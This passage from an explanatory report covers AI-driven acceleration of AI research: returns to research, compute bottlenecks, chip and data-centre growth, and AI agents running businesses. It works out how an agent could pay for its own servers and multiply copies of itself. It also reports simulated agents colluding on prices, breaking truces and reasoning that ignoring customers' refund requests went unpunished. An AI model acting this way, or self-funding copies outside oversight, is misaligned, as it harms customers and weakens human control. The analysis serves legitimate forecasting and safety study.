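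While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If both exponents are 1, a company that doubles its research staff every year can double its efficiency every year, but efficiency growth fades when it stops hiring. Economists have found that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has likewise taken more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in step with A:

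growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to software research, or r. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and fizzles out if r is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and β is 1, the next ones take:

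| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

At r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 93 months, just under eight years. At r = 0.8, efficiency has risen about 46-fold by then and is still growing, but more and more slowly. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point.

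The value of β affects the pace but not the threshold. With r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, for example, the second doubling takes 11.2 months instead of 10.4.

### How large is r?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They reasoned that it should be possible to estimate r from the record of human researchers, before AI takes over the work. If software doubles every 9 months while the total amount of research doubles every 18 months, r is 2.

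They collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, but its r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. If the real effort grew faster than that count, r is lower than the estimate.

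These figures also leave out improvements that companies make after training, such as better tools for agents, and most of the value of entirely new skills. Eth and Davidson think each could as much as double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year to run more experiments. Forethought therefore lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. With β = 1, each doubling could take anything from half as long as the last to 41% longer, so the evidence is compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle.

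A fizzle could still be fast at first. The chips that train a leading model can also run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so research effort would jump once those copies could replace human researchers. Eth and Davidson suppose that this cuts the time software takes to double for the first time to a month. With r = 0.7 (and λ = 1 in their version), the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. With r = 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

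How far an intelligence explosion could go depends on how much room for improvement is left. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in the 30 years it takes to become a productive adult. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, its training efficiency could double about nine more times before reaching the human level. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand.

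Each generation of AI also needs a training run, which can take months. If runs always took three months, a company could train only four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had. But it could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If each run took half as long as the last, the runs would take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and any number of them would take less than six months in total. Eth and Davidson expect training time to slow an explosion without necessarily preventing it.

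### When AI does only part of the research

People and AI currently do the research together, and the amount of research doesn't simply rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure each link in the feedback loop separately. They express each link as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

In the main loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds new algorithmic improvements. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of these two links, so it is zero if either elasticity is zero. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, the strength is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

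Existing software also affects discovery directly, because researchers build on what they know but have already used up the easier ideas. In the Jones model this effect is 1 − β. There is a self-sustaining acceleration when

(1 − β) + strength of the main loop > 1

A loop of strength 0.6 is too weak if β is 1, but strong enough if β is 0.5. AI doesn't have to do all the research to pass this threshold.

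The strength can also change over time. Suppose that training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by 90% makes training about 1.8 times more efficient, but even eliminating it would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It ends when there is no more room to improve that step, unless AI learns to improve the other one too.

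Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. An AI might keep getting better at reducing the compute needed for training, because a computer can quickly test each change, but hardly improve at running a business. Algorithmic progress can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into it. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near future, probably in programming, mathematics and other fields with clear tests.

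This weakens the popular argument, which usually treats intelligence as one quantity that grows all at once. But a narrow system might discover how to learn from much less data, and its successors could use that discovery to learn almost anything.

Developers can also spend a model's earnings on more chips and data. These financial feedback loops add to the software loop, so AI progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak. Cunningham and colleagues leave the financial loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they are slower.

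### How strong is the loop now?

To put numbers on the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × gain in research per index point × index points from efficiency > 1

Their return to research is the same ratio as r, except that research effort includes computing power as well as people. They assume algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, based on estimates of pretraining progress up to 2023. Chips and research staff also roughly tripled each year, so their estimate of the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

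Across many models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grew 2.72-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. Doubling efficiency should therefore produce a model that scores 4.5 points higher. To keep the growth rate from falling, those 4.5 points have to double the amount of research, so each point has to increase it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had increased its research by 15%.

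Nobody has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Multiplying the three factors then gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Doubling efficiency would therefore increase research about 1.5-fold, which is not enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

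Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values that Cunningham and colleagues use | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 23% | 9% |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Most of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 15% recently |

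The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's best guess, and if it is right, the loop is already strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which staff became 1.2 times as productive over the first 8 points and a further 3.3 times over the next 8. The average gain is still 9% per point, but the gain per point over the last 8 is just at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out an acceleration soon.

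They also describe another way to estimate the gain, using older data on the trade-off between training and inference. These data suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of an AI. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI, which on these numbers would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

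### Does AI really make researchers four times as productive?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It came from surveying staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites evidence that people answer such surveys unreliably. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure would measure only how much faster people work, but progress also depends on experiments that take as long as before.

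The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) ran this figure through several economic models, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Writing code is also just one part of the job, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

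There is also disagreement over how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through such gains would take a roughly 40-fold increase in productivity, about ten times the increase it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making the researchers' work five times faster would be enough. By August 2026, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

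### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

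Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

If AI instantly did the 26% of the work it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speedup could be smaller, because people have to check the results, or larger, because AI also speeds up tasks that people still lead. Some of the tasks AI leads may also be ones that nobody would have bothered to do without it.

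Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, which suggests that AI can help with more than coding. But Claude was making single choices at moments Anthropic had picked, and a research project needs many good choices in a row.

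Agents working alone did less well in a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had been competing. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress had almost stopped by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. If this is typical, agents would soon exhaust the easy ideas, and companies would gain little from running them for longer. But the result comes from one task and a single run, and stronger models might keep finding improvements.

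The faster rise in ECI scores since 2024 is only weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR researchers extensive access to internal information. It let them publish their main conclusions but removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

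## Would a fixed supply of chips stop the acceleration?

The Jones equation has a single term for research, R, and so far R has doubled whenever the number of AI researchers doubled. But researchers also need chips, because they usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect this to become a bottleneck. Once all the chips a company sets aside for experiments are running well-designed experiments, adding AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue of untested ideas. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow however clever the researchers were.

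### Trading chips for thinking

Better thinking can replace some experiments. A good researcher rules out weak ideas in advance, tests the rest on small models and stops a run early when it is going badly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers' work and compute can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the same research done at the lowest cost will increase its compute per person by σ%. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A taxi firm that needs exactly one driver for each car has a σ of 0, since extra drivers are useless without extra cars.

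The usual formula for combining two such inputs, with equal weights, is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, including the work of AI researchers. Let both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and then raise L to 100 while K stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and

R = (½ + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

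A hundred times the labour therefore gives about twice the research in one case and about 30 times in the other. The gap widens as labour keeps growing:

| σ | Research with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

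The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute had a weight of one-fifth instead of one-half, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 5 instead of 2. Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. A company that already had more chips than its staff could use well would gain more from extra researchers than the table shows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects whether an explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips, assuming that AI can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above 1, the returns to software research, r, must be above 1, as before. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, r must be above 2, because doubling the labour raises research only 1.41-fold. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without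 AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted from people to compute in response. Compute per employee rose more than proportionally to the fall in its relative price, giving an estimate for σ of 2.58. If this estimate is right, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, and a software intelligence explosion is possible.

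Their alternative model accounts for the growth in the size of the leading AI models. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. The number of these that a company can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute needed for a full training run. With this ratio as the input, σ was estimated at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but 0, the taxi firm's value, is within the estimate's margin of error.

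A simplified example shows how the same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth relative to wages, leading training runs become 100 times larger, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. If compute is measured in FLOP, its price falls tenfold and its use per researcher rises 100-fold, so σ is ln 100 ÷ ln 10, or 2. If compute is measured in frontier experiments, its price rises tenfold, because each experiment takes 100 times as many FLOP. The company runs the same number of experiments per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

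Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data, and the estimate near 0 depends on how staff numbers changed. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which is low enough to imply a ceiling on research.

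There is some reason to prefer the estimate near 0. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the disagreement as unresolved and as the crux of the debate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that an AI company could randomly vary how much staff and compute its teams get and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

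### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

There is no reliable estimate of σ for AI research, so sceptics have borrowed one from US manufacturing, where a 2014 study put σ between workers and machinery at 0.7. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, that value would limit AI software progress to five or six times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

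Economists' estimates of σ for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies a ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times the present speed. Davidson points out that these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but not to expect a higher σ, because the true value outside the observed range could also be lower.

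Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. But they would have to find these new ways of working with few experiments, and sceptics doubt they could.

His point about the quality of researchers is stronger. The borrowed estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones, and Whitfill and Wu treat all research labour as alike. Forecasters asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but better judgement would clearly let a company learn more from each experiment.

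Davidson's most important argument is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. If the method also doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run, both inputs to the formula double, and so does research, whatever the value of σ.

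A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the leading models count, and that companies make those models bigger as methods improve. Davidson answers that researchers might learn enough from smaller runs. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

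That history is evidence against the idea that near-frontier experiments strictly limit progress. It doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because total compute rose throughout. Small experiments can also mislead researchers about improvements that depend on scale, such as Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data.

Some improvements might be useless without larger training runs, even if AI could find them by thought alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality beyond the amount of compute adds nothing. With 10 units of compute, better algorithms could raise capability from 10 to at most 100.

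More AI researchers and experiments that use less compute might also fail to sustain the acceleration if the researchers duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would.

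Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. He doubts that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. They could optimise every part of the code, stop unpromising experiments early, and build better tools around existing models. An explosion might need only one of these methods to work. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

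Within Davidson's range, the exact value of σ makes little difference at first but a large difference later. A hundred times the labour gives 6 times the research at σ = 0.83 and 10 times at σ = 1. A million times the labour gives 24 times the research at σ = 0.83 and 1,000 times at σ = 1. He therefore expects compute to limit an intelligence explosion mainly in its later stages. Very tentatively, he gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

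### When AI can do only some of the research

Davidson, Whitfill and Wu all consider an AI that can take over a researcher's whole job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks instead how quickly AI must take over research tasks for progress to accelerate. The only compute in this model is inference compute, which runs the AI researchers.

Tadepalli uses "capability" narrowly to mean the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

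An explosion needs fast progress in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at them. If AI can do only half of the tasks, people still have to do the rest, however efficient the AI becomes. With the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, research then can't rise above about six times what the people could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

Now suppose that AI can do nearly every task, but a company with 100 human researchers has only enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more. Its total research can't exceed the work of 1,000 people. Automating further tasks would only spread the same AI labour more thinly.

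Tadepalli measures progress on each side as a return, which, like r, is the number of doublings for each doubling of research input. Efficiency on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Tadepalli estimated the capability return from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credited 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, so each doubling of research input raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

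Both returns have to be above 1. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten or more, and this uncertainty affects the results more than any other in the model. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth,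 but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

In Tadepalli's model, σ describes how well more work on some research tasks makes up for less work on others, and so how well AI labour can replace human labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated a different σ, which describes how well labour can replace compute. Nobody has measured Tadepalli's σ for AI research, and the central value of 0.61 comes from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy.

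The model does not include experimental compute, so the 49% figure does not answer the sceptics' objection. If experiments ran short of chips, explosions would be less common. An AI with better research judgement than any person could make them more common, but such judgement counts for little in the model. The capability return also rests on very few long tasks. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours.

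### How fast the supply of chips can grow

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months, but not for several years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the previous two years will always make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold.

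If the sceptics are right that σ is close to 0, research could grow only as fast as the compute for experiments. If that compute grew 2.5-fold a year and r were 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. AI would keep improving quickly, but its progress would speed up only if the supply of chips grew faster.

AI could help with that in two ways. In the chip-technology loop, it helps engineers design better chips, which then run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more chip factories and the equipment inside them. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, show the combined effect of better technology and greater production. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The average chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so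 total computing power doubled.

Both loops are much slower than one that only involves software. Engineers have to manufacture and test each new design, and a new chip factory takes years to build. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AI cannot speed up such physical work without limit, and that this will dampen self-improvement.

### Paying for more data centres

The investment loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres, can increase one company's compute without any new technology. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year.

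For the loop to sustain itself, each round of spending has to buy a percentage increase in compute at least as large as the last. If a company doubled its compute and its revenue rose by only half, that revenue would pay for a smaller percentage increase next time. So far, outside investors have funded most of the AI companies' spending, so the pace depends heavily on how much those investors expect AI to earn.

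The large cloud companies are also nearing the limit of what they can pay for out of income. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To spend more than that cash, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

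The site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, at $50,000 for each H100 equivalent, and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. It held the record for computing power at a single site until SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee overtook it. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

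Electricity use is growing too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI estimated that they needed tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state uses.

Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, a little more than twice the cost of New Carlisle.

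If AI raised growth across the economy, there would be far more money to invest in chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists, puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated. This figure assumes a σ of 1 between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people. With a lower σ, the human tasks would hold growth back, although the economists think AI could overcome this by automating new tasks fast enough.

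Larger projects also take longer to turn money into working chips, because very large sites need new buildings and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the effect by assuming that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to this lead time. A tenfold increase that would otherwise take two years then takes three, and a cluster that would have arrived around 2030 on the earlier trend arrives around 2035. A company could still increase its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses, but this would leave fewer for experiments.

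## Could an AI earn enough money to pay for its own computing?

In the earn-and-rent scenario, an AI reinvests its own income, as AI companies already do with theirs. It finds paying customers, rents servers with the money and uses the servers to earn more. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for breaking even:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

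E[R] is the agent's expected income over some period, such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside software, renting servers and storage, and making payments, and for failed attempts. An agent that doesn't meet this condition depends on someone else's money.

### What an hour of work costs

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Input usually makes up most of an agent's bill, because the agent rereads its instructions and recent history before every step. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million over 72 hours. At the prices above, those tokens would cost $3,100, nearly 90% of it for input. The agents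 ran on a mixture of models, and the actual bill was about $2,800, or $5.60 per agent per hour.

Some models are cheaper to run, such as the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5, for which Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour. An AI with access to its own parameters could also rent chips directly, for $1.50–3.00 an hour each. A large model needs several chips at once, so renting them saves money only if many copies of the model share them.

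Now suppose the agent spends all its profit on starting more copies of itself. Let r be the income of each copy per hour, c its running cost per hour, and F the money needed to start another copy. The number of copies then grows at the rate

g = (r − c) ÷ F

and doubles every ln 2 ÷ g hours. If c is $5.60 and each new copy starts with enough money to run for 30 days, F is 720 × $5.60, or $4,032:

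| Income per hour | Profit per hour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 | −$0.60 | The first copy runs out of money after 280 days |
| $5.70 | $0.10 | Copies double every 3.2 years |
| $7.00 | $1.40 | Copies double every 83 days |
| $11.20 | $5.60 | Copies double every 21 days |

An agent earning $7 an hour could grow from one copy to 1,024, which is ten doublings, in about 2.3 years. At $11.20 an hour, this would take seven months. With an income only 9% above its costs, an agent could grow as fast as AI companies' revenue, which has been tripling each year.

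This growth is exponential at a constant rate, because each copy earns the same as the last. The rate would rise only if having more servers raised each copy's income or lowered its costs.

### When every worker is a copy

At first, an AI agent could earn far more than it costs to run. As long as people do most of the work in a market, their wages set the price. If a freelance programmer charges $50 an hour and an agent can do the same work for $5.60, the agent can undercut the programmer and still make a large profit.

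But anyone else can rent the same model. A second agent can offer the work for $40 and a third for $30, and they have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $5.60. Qu and colleagues expect cheap copies to push down pay for routine digital work, especially entry-level programming.

Suppose each doubling of the number of agents in a line of work lowers the hourly price by 10%. Starting from $7, the price falls to $6.30, then $5.67, then $5.10, which is below cost. The agents therefore stop multiplying after just over two doublings.

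AIs could agree not to compete, but such agreements are hard to keep. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a simulation in which three models ran rival vending machines and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

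An agent could keep a larger margin if it had something its competitors lacked, such as a better model or a good reputation. It could also move into new kinds of work as old ones became crowded. More servers wouldn't provide any of these advantages directly.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

The simulation comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

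Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in tests released that summer. The figures are only roughly comparable because the machines in the article competed with each other.

Each run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $3,000–5,000, before input tokens. A balance of $11,182 might therefore cover the model's running costs, but simulated customers are easier to find than real ones, and mistreating them has fewer consequences. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, and in one run reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear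 penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so avoiding refunds was not necessary for success.

### Shops with an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase in 2025, a version of Claude called Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

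The second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

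People still stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and rescued Claudius from bad deals, including a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Also, most of the customers were employees of the company that makes Claude, so the shop didn't have to find customers elsewhere.

Andon Labs' later shops had to attract the public. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market in San Francisco, gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, and let it choose the stock, set prices and manage the staff. After five months just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. The shop took in about $20,000, and the AI cost about the same, or roughly $5.50 an hour if Luna ran day and night. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost almost exactly that much. A reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*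 (2026) found that revenue was far below the AI bill, so the true cost may have been higher.

The rent was $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. Over five months, rent and AI together cost nearly three times what the shop took in, not counting wages and stock. Luna had estimated it needed about $500 a day to break even, but it took in about $130. Its pricing didn't help, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

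An AI agent running a café in Stockholm did worse. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the agent, Mona, started with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) and had 18,486 left after less than three months. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked building.

### Selling online

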